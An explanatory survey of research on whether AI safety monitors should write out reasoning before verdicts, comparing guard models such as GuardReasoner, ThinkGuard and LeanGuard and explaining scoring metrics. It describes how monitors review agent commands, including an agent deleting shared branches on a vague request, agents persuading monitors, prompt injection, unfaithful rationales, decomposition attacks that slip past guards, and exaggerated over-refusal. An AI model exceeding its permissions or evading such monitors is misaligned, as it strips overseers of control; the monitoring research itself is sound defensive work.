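# Should AI safety monitors reason step by step before judging?

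## What safety monitors do and how their verdicts are scored

A safety monitor is a model that reads what another AI system receives, writes or does and judges whether it breaks a rule. Companies use monitors to screen the questions chatbots receive and the answers they give, and to review the actions of AI agents, which run commands and change files on a user's behalf. Since August 2026, a monitor has by default reviewed the commands of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for subscribers on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

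One case, which Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, shows the kind of decision such a monitor makes. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it can exist on the user's own machine, on a server shared with colleagues, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* treats this as a command to block because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

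A monitor needs a policy, the written rules it applies to reach a verdict. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces part of the default policy, including a rule called "Git Destructive" that covers deleting remote branches. The policy must also define what counts as permission. Under Anthropic's configuration guide, a user can override such a rule by describing the exact action, but a general request like "clean up the repo" does not count.

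A single-pass monitor gives its verdict, the final label, with no written reasoning. Given the request, the command and the policy, its whole output would be one word: *block*. A reasoning monitor writes first and labels afterwards. Its output might look like this (the wording is invented):

> The user wants old branches deleted but hasn't said which ones. This command deletes branches from the shared server, which the policy lists as destructive, and a vague request does not authorise that. The user may have meant local copies. Verdict: block.

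A monitor's chain of thought is the text it writes before the verdict, while working towards an answer. Its rationale is the reasons it states for that verdict. The user may never see those reasons. In most sessions, the current version of Claude Code's monitor returns only the name of the rule that the command matched, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The case for written reasoning must therefore rest at least partly on making verdicts correct more often, and not only on giving people something to read.

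### The monitor's reasoning and the monitored model's

The coding agent may have written a chain of thought before it issued the delete command. Whether a monitor is shown that text is a separate design choice from whether the monitor writes out its own reasoning. The two are easy to confuse because the literature uses "chain-of-thought monitor" for a monitor that reads the other model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) defines it as an automated system that reads a reasoning model's chain of thought, together with other relevant information, and flags what looks suspicious. The definition doesn't require the monitor to reason in writing, and the paper lists monitors built on reasoning models as something future work could try.

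OpenAI has since built such a monitor for its internal coding agents. It runs on a reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and reads both the agents' tool use and their reasoning, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code can write its own reasoning, but Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what the monitor reads, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. In the branch case, the monitor would see the user's request and the delete command, but no argument from the agent that the branches were surely abandoned.

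There is good reason to show the monitor the agent's reasoning too. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also reports that access often helps substantially, but adds that a chain of thought can leave out things that influenced the model. These findings are about what a monitor should read, and they don't settle whether it should write anything before its verdict.

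One experiment suggests that a monitor can be trained to write out reasoning and still be mediocre at judging another model's. *ReasoningShield* (2025) introduced a monitor trained specifically to judge other models' reasoning, and compared it with GuardReasoner, a monitor trained to write out its own. When both were built on the same one-billion-parameter base model, ReasoningShield averaged 87.5 on F1 (a detection score out of 100, explained below) on other models' reasoning traces, and GuardReasoner averaged 78.7. An eight-billion-parameter GuardReasoner reached only 80.6. The monitors' training data also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the value of writing out reasoning.

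### How a verdict becomes a score

Most monitors can give a more fine-grained verdict than yes or no. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained their monitor to begin its output with either "safe" or "unsafe", so that the probability of that first token serves as a score.

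Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, describe the procedure for both kinds of monitor. Without reasoning, they append the opening of the answer field to the prompt and read off the probabilities of the two labels that could come next. Writing *x* for the item under review, the score is

score(x) = P(unsafe | x) / [P(unsafe | x) + P(safe | x)]

When the monitor reasons first, it finishes its chain of thought, *r*, before the answer field is appended and the two probabilities are read. The formula is the same, but each probability now depends on *r* as well as *x*. If the monitor samples its reasoning with some randomness, as language models commonly do, a second run on the same command can produce a different chain and therefore a different score.

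The operator then picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every item that scores at or above it. With a threshold of 0.5, each item gets the more likely label. A lower threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms. In the branch case, a team loses its shared branches when the monitor misses a violation. Each false alarm is much less harmful because it only interrupts a harmless command, but harmless commands are far more common. Chegini and colleagues give the example of a classifier that wrongly flags 10% of harmless queries. On a large service, it would turn away legitimate requests from a great many people.

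Suppose a monitor reviews 110 commands, of which 10 are violations and 100 are harmless. The figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Violations flagged (of 10) | Harmless items flagged (of 100) | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9 | 20 | 31% | 90% | 20% | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 80% | 8% | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 3 | 67% | 60% | 3% | 0.63 |
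| 0.95 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 40% | 1% | 0.53 |

Take the row for 0.50. The monitor flags 16 commands and 8 of them are violations, so its precision, the share of flagged items that really are violations, is 50%. Its recall, the share of real violations that it flags, is 8 out of 10. The false negative rate is one minus recall, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 8 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

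F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. A monitor therefore cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Many papers multiply F1 by 100, so they report 0.875 as 87.5.

To measure recall at 1% false positives, the tester first moves the threshold until the monitor flags at most 1% of the harmless items, then measures the share of violations it still catches. In the table, the last row meets this limit, and the monitor catches 40% of violations there, compared with 80% at its default setting.

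F1 and recall at 1% false positives can rank two monitors in opposite orders. At a threshold of 0.50, a second monitor might catch 9 of the 10 violations and wrongly flag only 5 harmless commands. Its F1 would be 0.75, higher than the first monitor's 0.62. But if those 5 harmless commands score about as high as the real violations, raising the threshold until only one of them is still flagged might leave only 2 violations flagged. The second monitor's recall at 1% false positives would then be 20%, half that of the first. The F1 score doesn't show this because it describes a single threshold.

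Which number matters more depends largely on how rare violations are. In the invented table, one command in eleven is a violation, but violations may be much rarer in real traffic. If a million commands contained 100 violations, and the first monitor kept its 40% recall and 1% false positive rate, it would catch 40 violations and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or 250 for every catch. Its precision would fall from 80% to 0.4% although the monitor hadn't changed. Because precision and F1 depend on the mix of items in the test, a high F1 on a benchmark with many harmful examples is a poor guide to how many false alarms an operator will face.

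Recall at 1% false positives has its own weakness, because a handful of items can decide it. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists XSTest, a set of 446 model responses, among the standard benchmarks. One percent of XSTest's harmless items is at most four, so a few odd scores or wrong labels can move the threshold a long way. Results on larger sets, or averages over several sets, deserve more trust.

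### From label-only guards to reasoning monitors

Earlier moderation tools were classifiers that learned from thousands of labelled examples and, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, were not given the policy behind the labels. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, used a language model instead. It is a guard model, meaning a safety monitor trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Its input includes the policy, written as a numbered list of categories, and it returns a label plus the number of any category the text violates. It also judges the two sides of a conversation separately. In one of its examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the answer is unsafe, under the category of criminal planning. Other developers followed the same template with guard models such as WildGuard,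 Aegis and ShieldGemma. In January 2025 Liu and colleagues released GuardReasoner, which writes out reasoning steps before its labels, and more reasoning guards followed. In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model that accepts whatever policy a developer supplies. Llama Guard could already take an unfamiliar policy in its prompt, but gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons in writing about how the policy applies.

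This history makes the evidence hard to interpret, because a newer guard that reasons usually also differs from an older one that doesn't in its base model and training data, and any of these differences could explain a better score. The cleanest test is a same-base comparison, in which researchers train the same model on the same data with and without reasoning. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, ran one on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, ran another on smaller models. They reached different conclusions about whether reasoning helps.

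### Where the three designs part

Liu and colleagues argue that a monitor should reason before every verdict because reasoning improves detection, explains the decision and helps the monitor handle new kinds of harm. Na argues that moderation is a bounded labelling task, and that a monitor can give its verdict directly without losing accuracy. Anthropic and, in some domains, OpenAI use a two-stage monitor because reasoning about every item would take too much time and computing power. A fast check screens everything, and a reasoning check examines only what the fast check flags.

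Apart from cost, the disagreement is partly about how much recall a monitor keeps when false alarms must be rare. Reasoning could make its scores more accurate or merely make it more confident in its mistakes. There is also disagreement about whether reasoning helps with subtle violations, and with novel ones that resemble no training example.

Monitors read material that strangers may have written, which can contain a prompt injection, text planted in the hope that the model will follow it as an instruction. Thinking at length about such text might help a monitor recognize the attack, or might give the attack more chances to influence the verdict.

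A rationale is faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. The hypothetical monitor above cited a vague request and a shared server, but it might have blocked any command containing the word "delete" and generated a rationale to fit that verdict.

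## The case for reasoning before every verdict

Liu and colleagues built GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, to correct three faults they see in guard models that return only a label. First, training on labels alone does little to teach a guard to reason, which limits its accuracy. Second, when a verdict looks wrong, a developer has no reasoning to inspect. Third, a guard trained on a fixed list of harm categories performs poorly on kinds of harm that aren't on the list.

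Other developers make a similar case. *RSafe* (2025), which describes a guard trained by reinforcement learning, predicts that deliberate reasoning will help against adversarial prompts and newly emerging harms. In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) borrow psychologists' distinction between fast and slow thinking. They argue that quick classification often fails to tell harmful content from merely sensitive content because it doesn't consider intent and context.

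### Why writing out steps could help

It isn't obvious that reasoning should improve a verdict, since the monitor learns nothing new by writing. Its chain of thought comes from the material it has read, its own weights and some random sampling. Write *y* for the correct label, *x* for everything the monitor reads and *r* for the chain of thought. In the notation of information theory,

I(y; x, r) = I(y; x)

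where I measures how much the quantities after the semicolon reveal about *y*. Adding the chain leaves the total unchanged.

A chain of reasoning can give a monitor more computation before its verdict. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A single-pass monitor must reach its verdict in one pass through those layers, while a reasoning monitor makes a pass for every token it writes, and each pass can use what the earlier ones produced.

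This might matter in a variant of the branch case, again with invented details. Under the policy, the monitor must block any deletion of branches on the shared server unless the user named the exact branch. The user writes, "Delete login-fix and old-search from the server, but leave anything Priya has worked on." Earlier in the session, the agent listed each branch with the last person to change it, and Priya's name appeared beside old-search. The agent now issues a single command that deletes both.

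A monitor that reasons step by step would start with the user's request, which was to delete two branches on a condition. The rule on deletions applies because both branches are on the server. The exception for named branches clearly covers login-fix. It seems to cover old-search too, but the earlier listing shows that Priya worked on that branch, so the user's condition doesn't allow its deletion. The right verdict is to block the command, because it deletes both branches and the user allowed only the deletion of login-fix.

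Several of these steps depend on the result of an earlier one, and a superficial reading suggests the wrong verdict. The user wrote "delete" and typed both names, so a monitor that quickly matched the request to the command would let the command through. A large model might still get this right in one pass, since it has dozens of layers in which to combine the facts. But exceptions can have their own exceptions, and a long enough chain of them would take more steps than the model has layers.

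Complexity theory gives a precise account of how intermediate tokens extend what a transformer can compute as its input grows. Earlier work had shown that a transformer with no intermediate tokens can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰, roughly those a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input. Under standard conjectures, that class leaves out some simple step-by-step tasks, such as running an arbitrary finite-state machine, a device that reads one symbol at a time and updates a state after each. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a slightly generalised transformer can run any such machine if its chain of thought grows in proportion to the input. If the chain grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight, and they identified no concrete problem where it would help.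 Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, also describe transformers with a chain of thought as strictly more powerful than those without.

The theorems are suggestive at best for monitors. They concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights on inputs of unlimited length, whereas a monitor reads inputs of limited length with the weights its training produced. Checking an exception to a rule takes a few steps, which a single pass may be able to do, but only experiments can show whether it can.

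### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

Liu and colleagues began with four public datasets of prompts and responses with labels but no reasoning. They gave GPT-4o each prompt, the chatbot's response and the correct labels, and asked it to write the steps that lead to those labels. They also told it to make each step as small as possible and to keep the reasoning consistent with the conclusion. This produced 127,544 examples with 460,659 steps, or about 3.6 steps each. Because GPT-4o was given the labels, its reasoning shows how to argue for a label, which may differ from how a model would find one.

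The next stage was supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce these examples. Liu and colleagues used three Llama models, with one, three and eight billion parameters. The model receives an instruction *I*, a user's prompt *X* and a chatbot's response *S*, and learns to output the reasoning *R* followed by the labels *Y*. The labels answer three questions: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. Training minimises

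L = −E[log P_θ(R, Y | I, X, S)]

where E is the average over the examples and θ stands for the model's weights. In words, training makes GPT-4o's reasoning and the correct labels more probable.

In the last stage, Liu and colleagues used preference training on hard examples. They ran the trained model several times on each example, with enough randomness for its answers to differ, and counted the example as hard if some answers were right and others wrong. They also trained three more models on different parts of the data and added the examples that were hard for those models. From each hard example, they took one correct and one incorrect output, including the reasoning. They trained the eight-billion-parameter model on about 15,000 of these pairs.

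The objective is a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour one output over another. Each output gets a score

s(R, Y) = β log [P_θ(R, Y | I, X, S) / P_ref(R, Y | I, X, S)]

P_ref is the output's probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. The score therefore measures how much more likely the output has become since then. The constant β, set to 0.01, controls how closely the new model must stay to the reference. With R⁺ and Y⁺ for the correct output, and R⁻ and Y⁻ for the incorrect one, the loss is

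L = −E[α log σ(s(R⁺, Y⁺) − s(R⁻, Y⁻))]

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the correct output's score pulls ahead of the incorrect one's. The weight α makes harder examples count for more:

α = 1 + Norm(k_wrong − k_right, γ)

Here k_wrong and k_right are the numbers of wrong and right answers the model gave on that example, and Norm rescales their difference to lie between −γ and γ. Since γ was 0.2, the weights range from 0.8 for the easiest of these examples to 1.2 for the hardest.

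An output counts as correct if its labels are correct, so the objective also rewards poor arguments that happen to reach the right verdict.

### GuardReasoner's benchmark results

Liu and colleagues compared GuardReasoner with 22 other systems on 13 benchmarks. Averaged over the three tasks, the eight-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 84.1. Among label-only guards, Llama Guard 3, which is built on the same Llama model, scored 63.3, and WildGuard, which is similar in size, scored 82.0. GPT-4o scored 78.6 when prompted to think step by step. The abstract gives GuardReasoner's lead over GPT-4o as 5.74 points, but the averages in the paper put it at 5.47.

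GuardReasoner was best at detecting harmful prompts and harmful responses, beating the runner-up by about three points on each. GPT-4 was slightly better at detecting refusals. Even the one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner averaged 81.8, close to the seven-billion-parameter WildGuard.

The general-purpose models often declined to process the test items, apparently because the items contained harmful text. GPT-4o declined 37% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 43%, and Liu and colleagues scored each of these cases as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal". Declining so often makes these models less convenient as monitors, but scoring it this way put them at a disadvantage and makes their scores a poor measure of their judgement.

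As evidence for the claim about explanations, Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to recheck the items GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong, showing them its predictions and explanations. After the annotators corrected what they took to be labelling errors, GuardReasoner's average rose from 84.1 to 91.0. The corrections were bound to favour GuardReasoner, because the annotators reviewed only the cases where it disagreed with the label and could see its explanations as they did so. On harmful prompts, its F1 rose by 8.8 points, while Llama Guard 3's rose by 0.9. The explanations may well have exposed real mistakes in the benchmarks, but Liu and colleagues call this a crude proxy for explainability.

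### Guards that give their reasons after the verdict

ThinkGuard also learns from written reasons, but it gives its verdict before them. Wen and colleagues took BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled conversations, and had GPT-4o and a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write critiques that justify the labels. They then trained Llama Guard 3 on the sum of two losses, one for predicting the label and one for writing the critique:

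L = L_label + L_critique

In use, ThinkGuard outputs the label, then any categories the text violates, then the critique. An operator who wants only the label can stop generation after the label. Because the critique comes last, it cannot influence the verdict, so any gain in accuracy must come from what the model learned during training.

ThinkGuard averaged an F1 of 74.8 across four benchmarks, compared with 72.3 for a control that Wen and colleagues trained on labels alone. It was well ahead on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots (63.5 to 56.0), and on WildGuardMix (78.7 to 73.8). The control did slightly better on BeaverTails, which supplied the training data.

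Wen and colleagues also tried putting the explanation first, as GuardReasoner does, and accuracy on BeaverTails fell from 81.2% to 78.1%. Macro F1, which gives every harm category equal weight, fell from 76.4 to 69.3. This result counts against putting the reasoning before the verdict.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, describes a guard whose first token names one of 28 harm categories or "safe". Operators can use that token's probability as a confidence score and set a different threshold for each category. The guard then writes an explanation if asked. To test whether the explanation should come first instead, the developers trained a version on two million examples and ran it both ways on eight groups of benchmarks. After supervised training alone, giving the label first worked better on all eight. However, the guard's standard training puts the label first,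 which may have handicapped the other order.

The developers then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct labels and letting it find its own reasoning. Explaining first now scored higher than labelling first on six of the eight groups. The largest lead was 2.9 points, on multilingual prompts, and the others were under one point. Copying a teacher's explanations may therefore not be enough, and a model may need practice at reasoning its way to correct labels. GuardReasoner's preference training gives it some of that practice. Reinforcement learning doesn't always help, though. Sreedhar and colleagues applied the same algorithm to a reasoning guard, and its average F1 fell by 1.1%. Alibaba released its guard without the reinforcement learning because the gains were marginal when the label came first, and explaining first was slower.

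### The NVIDIA comparison

Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether the gains reported for reasoning guards would hold up under controlled conditions. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the harm categories, a conversation and its correct labels, and had it reason about why the labels were right. In a sample of 100 of the first reasoning traces, they found repetition, overthinking and explicit references to the labels the model was supposed to be working out. They filtered the traces with text-matching rules and a second model, and regenerated the bad ones.

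They then trained the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model twice on WildGuardMix, once on reasoning traces and labels and once on labels alone. The F1 scores below are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Item judged | Labels only | With reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompt | 72.4 | 79.3 | +6.9 |
| XSTest | Response | 87.9 | 93.8 | +5.9 |
| WildGuard test set | Response | 77.1 | 78.5 | +1.4 |
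| ToxicChat | Prompt | 71.7 | 72.5 | +0.8 |
| WildGuard test set | Prompt | 88.5 | 88.2 | −0.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompt | 84.2 | 83.8 | −0.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Prompt | 100.0 | 99.0 | −1.0 |
| JailbreakBench | Response | 86.1 | 85.0 | −1.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Response | 81.2 | 77.0 | −4.2 |
| Average | | 83.2 | 84.1 | +0.9 |

Reasoning helped on four of the nine tests and hurt on five. The average gain comes entirely from OpenAI Moderation and XSTest. On the other seven tests, the reasoning guard was about 0.7 points worse on average. Still, XSTest is designed to expose exaggerated caution, where a model objects to harmless text that merely looks dangerous, and checking for exceptions ought to prevent this kind of error. XSTest is also small, so its large gain deserves some caution.

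Repeated runs of the same trained guard typically varied by less than half a point, so the 0.9-point difference seems to be more than chance. But that variation reflects only randomness in generating the answers, and retraining the guard could shift the scores further.

The gain was larger on a smaller model, the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Its average F1 rose from 80.7 to 83.0, and reasoning helped on six of the nine tests. Weaker models may benefit more from step-by-step reasoning, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

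Sreedhar and colleagues also report that reasoning guards need much less data. A guard trained on 5,000 examples with traces scored 84.2, the same as one trained on the full set of about 87,000. The average score fell to 78.0 with 1,000 examples and 74.6 with 500, although 50 passes over a fixed set of 500 raised it to 82.8. Needing fewer examples helps anyone paying a large model to write traces. But the result doesn't show that reasoning caused the saving, because there is no score for a label-only guard trained on the same 5,000 examples. *ThinkGuard* has the closest comparison. Wen and colleagues trained guards with and without critiques on sets of increasing size, and critiques gave only a slight advantage with 3,000 and 6,000 examples, where it should have been largest if written reasons mainly saved data.

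The length of the traces hardly mattered. DeepSeek-R1's original traces were about 15 sentences, or 300 tokens, long. Sreedhar and colleagues had it compress them to between one and ten sentences and trained a guard on each version. The guard that wrote a single sentence of about 15 tokens averaged 84.1, the same as the one that wrote 300 tokens, though longer traces did keep an advantage under custom policies. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning helps by supplying computation, since removing 95% of the chain should then have lowered the score. Perhaps these benchmarks need only one intermediate step that fits in a sentence, such as naming the relevant harm.

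Another experiment suggests that the benefit may come from training on reasoning traces rather than from reasoning before each verdict. The researchers trained a guard on half the data with traces and half without, using a prefix to tell it whether to reason. The Llama version scored 84.6 when it reasoned and 84.7 when it didn't, compared with 83.2 for a guard trained only on labels. The traces may have taught the model something about harm that it could use without writing out its reasoning. This is plausible because they came from a far larger model that had been given the answers. They could therefore give the guard a good deal of outside information during training, which its own chain of thought can't do when it judges.

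With Gemma, by contrast, the guard trained in both modes scored 81.6 without reasoning and 83.0 with it, so more than half of its gain over the label-only guard depended on writing the reasoning out. *DT-Guard* (2026) trains a guard on reasoning but has it output only labels in use. It also found that the benefit of this training doesn't automatically carry over to answers given without reasoning. Training with full chains of thought made the guard worse at answering without them, but using them selectively made it better.

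### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

As noted earlier, most published gains come from comparing guards that differ in more than whether they reason. GuardReasoner, for example, beat Llama Guard 3 by 20.8 points, but the two learned from different data, although they share a base model. Liu and colleagues also trained a label-only guard on the WildGuard data, one of their four datasets. It averaged 78.9, which is 15.6 points above Llama Guard 3, so about three quarters of GuardReasoner's lead required no reasoning. Similarly, ThinkGuard beat the original Llama Guard 3 by 10.4 points on average F1, and the label-only control accounts for 7.9 of those points.

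The choice of benchmarks can also bias a comparison. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that its own guard had the highest average score for judging responses, 85.7, of all the guards it tested. One of the seven benchmarks in that average is S-Eval, whose dataset was also a main source of the guard's training data. Without S-Eval, the guard's average is 84.9, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard leads with 85.9.

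Liu and colleagues did run a comparison on identical data. These are the F1 scores for the eight-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard data | 74.3 | 74.7 | 87.7 | 78.9 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 66.1 | 79.8 | 56.6 | 67.5 |
| Traces and labels, all four datasets | 80.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 | 83.3 |
| The same, plus preference training | 81.1 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 84.0 |

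With all four datasets, adding traces raised the average by 15.9 points. But the label-only guard did much worse on prompts and refusals with four datasets than with one. Its refusal score fell from 87.7 to 56.6, which suggests that something went wrong when the researchers mixed the datasets. A lack of reasoning can't be the cause, because the guard trained on one dataset didn't reason either. On responses, where the extra data helped the label-only guard, traces added only 0.3 points. The gain on prompts is more promising. The guard trained with traces scored 6.1 points higher there than even the better label-only guard, although that guard had learned from about a third less data.

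The objection doesn't apply to the NVIDIA comparison, which found gains of 0.9 points on Llama and 2.3 on Gemma. It doesn't apply to ThinkGuard's 2.5-point lead over its label-only control either, but ThinkGuard gives its verdict first, so that lead is evidence for training on reasons. Alibaba compared reasoning before and after the verdict on the same model, and reasoning first did better only after reinforcement learning. *RealGuard* (2026), which proposes a guard that reasons in its internal states instead of in text, adds another matched comparison at three model sizes. It reports that training on written rationales scored 0.5 points higher than training on labels alone at one billion parameters, 0.2 lower at three billion and 0.7 higher at eight billion. In Na's experiments, which used the same base model throughout, a guard trained to give its verdict directly did as well as one trained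 with GuardReasoner's recipe.

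## The case for a verdict without written reasoning

Na argues that a guard model doesn't need to write out its reasoning because moderation is a bounded labelling task. The guard answers a few fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the chatbot refused it. A long calculation is different because each step depends on the previous one. Na cites Sprague and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a chain of thought gives large gains almost only on mathematical and symbolic problems.

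Na supports the argument by measuring how well a single number can separate harmful texts from harmless ones. Na took an encoder (a model that turns text into a list of numbers) trained to detect harm and projected its output onto a line, so that each text received one number. The AUC was 0.926, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful text had a 92.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. Na concludes that a single pass can make the decision, and that the decision has no step-by-step structure for a chain of thought to exploit.

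The second half of that conclusion goes too far. Most of the encoder's computation happens in the layers before the projection, and training pushes the encoder to produce numbers that a simple threshold at the end can separate into classes. Any accurate classifier of this type would look much the same. The measurement shows that one pass is enough for most of these texts, but the projection puts 7.4% of pairs in the wrong order, and reasoning might help with some of those.

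### How LeanGuard works

Na built LeanGuard, the trained encoder, from ModernBERT-large, a model with 395 million parameters. Llama and other chatbot models are decoders, which predict the next token, so they process each token using only the tokens before it. An encoder can use the whole text to process each token. Suppose a user writes "delete these branches" and adds an exception two sentences later. An encoder can take the exception into account when it processes the word "delete", while a decoder can combine the two only at tokens that come after both.

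LeanGuard reads the prompt and any response, *x*, and condenses them into one list of numbers, *h*. Three small output layers, called heads, then answer the three questions behind GuardReasoner's labels, one each:

h = Enc(x)

ŷ_k = argmax(W_k h)

Here *k* stands for one of the three questions. The matrix W_k turns *h* into two scores, one for each possible answer, and argmax picks the larger. Training minimises the sum of the three heads' errors,

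L = Σ_k CE(W_k h, y_k)

where y_k is the correct answer and CE, or cross-entropy, is large when the model gives that answer a low probability. LeanGuard never generates text, so it has no chain of thought to learn or write.

Na trained LeanGuard on the labels in GuardReasoner's training data, leaving out the reasoning. Over three runs, LeanGuard averaged an F1 of 82.90 on the 13 benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used. The released one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 82.05 under Na's scoring. LeanGuard matched or beat it on nine of the 13 benchmarks with roughly a hundredth of the computation. But the two guards differ in architecture, size and original training as well as in whether they reason, and LeanGuard's base model, ModernBERT, is newer. Na therefore claims only that a small single-pass guard is sufficient, and bases the case against reasoning on a comparison of guards that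 share a base model.

### The same model with and without reasoning

For that comparison, Na trained a small Llama model to produce GuardReasoner's reasoning traces followed by the labels, then trained the same model to produce only the labels, using the same data, optimiser and training schedule. Na repeated the experiment with T5-base, an older model that uses an encoder to read and a decoder to write. The F1 scores are averages over three runs.

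| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

On Llama, reasoning made no measurable difference. However, each version was run only three times, with a standard deviation between runs of at most 0.4 points. If the spread was near that limit, a real difference of almost a point in either direction could have gone undetected.

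On T5, reasoning lowered performance by seven points. Na suspects exposure bias caused the drop. During training, a model predicts each token from a correct sequence of earlier ones, but in use it must continue from its own output, where early mistakes can lead to more. Na treats the T5 result as supporting evidence only.

Undertraining of the reasoning version seems unlikely to explain Na's result. The Llama runs lasted only one epoch (one pass through the data) and used low-rank adapters, small matrices trained while the model's original weights stay frozen. Learning to write a couple of hundred tokens of argument plausibly takes more training than learning to write three labels. But Liu and colleagues trained all the weights of the same Llama model on the same kind of traces for three epochs, and it scored 81.01 before preference training, no higher than Na's reasoning version. Even after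 preference training, the finished GuardReasoner leads Na's label-only Llama by just 0.63 points. More training might have helped the label-only side too, since a longer schedule raised LeanGuard's score to 83.37.

Na's experiment also casts doubt on the gain that Liu and colleagues credited to reasoning. Their label-only guard, built on this one-billion-parameter model and trained on the same four datasets, scored 74.71, and adding reasoning traces raised the score by 6.3 points. Na's label-only version of the model scored 81.42, slightly higher than Liu's version with traces. Differences in scoring can't explain the gap between the two label-only guards, because the two teams' scores for the released GuardReasoner differ by only 0.3 points. The low score for Liu's eight-billion-parameter label-only guard had already suggested that something went wrong in training, and Na's result makes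 that explanation more likely.

Na concludes that reasoning brings no measurable gain "at both 1.24B and 3B", but the comparison supports a narrower claim. At three billion parameters, Na compared the released GuardReasoner with LeanGuard, a different model, so the two did not share the same base.

The benchmarks are also easy in ways that may hide a benefit from reasoning. LeanGuard matches the one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner after reading only the first 512 tokens, so most test texts must be short or reveal their harm early. Six of the 13 test sets come from the same collections as the training data, and they account for about 70% of the weight in the average because larger sets count for more within each task. A guard trained on thousands of similar examples has less to work out. Na acknowledges that reasoning might help on policies with several steps, rules that combine, or decisions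 that require looking something up.

### Wrong labels and small training sets

To test how well LeanGuard tolerates mistakes in its training labels, Na corrupted a random share of them and retrained it. Its F1 fell from 83.04 with clean labels to 82.16 with 10% corrupted, 81.54 with 20% and 80.56 with 30%. At 10%, LeanGuard still scored slightly higher than GuardReasoner trained on clean labels.

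These figures come from a single run, and Na trained no reasoning guard on the corrupted labels. A label-only T5 lost accuracy almost twice as fast as LeanGuard, so leaving out reasoning doesn't by itself make a guard robust. Reasoning guards may well be more fragile. GPT-4o wrote GuardReasoner's traces to justify given labels, so a wrong label would presumably have produced a misleading argument. Random errors are also relatively easy to tolerate because they partly cancel out, whereas human labellers who share a blind spot all err in the same direction.

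Na also found that LeanGuard could learn from less data, scoring 81.43 with a quarter of the examples (about 32,000). Sreedhar and colleagues had made a similar claim for reasoning guards, but neither study trained both kinds of guard on the same small set, so the results don't show which kind needs less data. When a policy changes, though, a label-only guard needs only new labels, while a reasoning guard also needs new traces.

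### Encoders on harder attacks

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) tried encoders on more difficult material. They trained two encoders, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, to recognise harmful answers from chatbots under attack, using the majority votes of seven existing judges as training labels. They then tested the encoders on 42,899 answers from four recent models.

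The smaller encoder reached an F1 of 54.7 and the larger one 44.9. Both beat the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 (38.5) and Llama Guard 3 (30.9). The best general-purpose models prompted as judges did much better, with 76.7 and 70.6. These scores need some caution because the correct labels describe the original prompts, and nobody checked the answers one by one. A judge could therefore be marked wrong for passing a refusal.

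The encoders had trouble with decomposition attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful request into four innocent-looking questions, then asks the chatbot to combine its answers. The smaller encoder missed 50.6% of the harmful results. The larger one missed only 11.6%, but it flagged answers of all kinds much more readily, and only 30% of the answers it flagged across the whole test were harmful. Both encoders received only the final question and answer, not the earlier questions.

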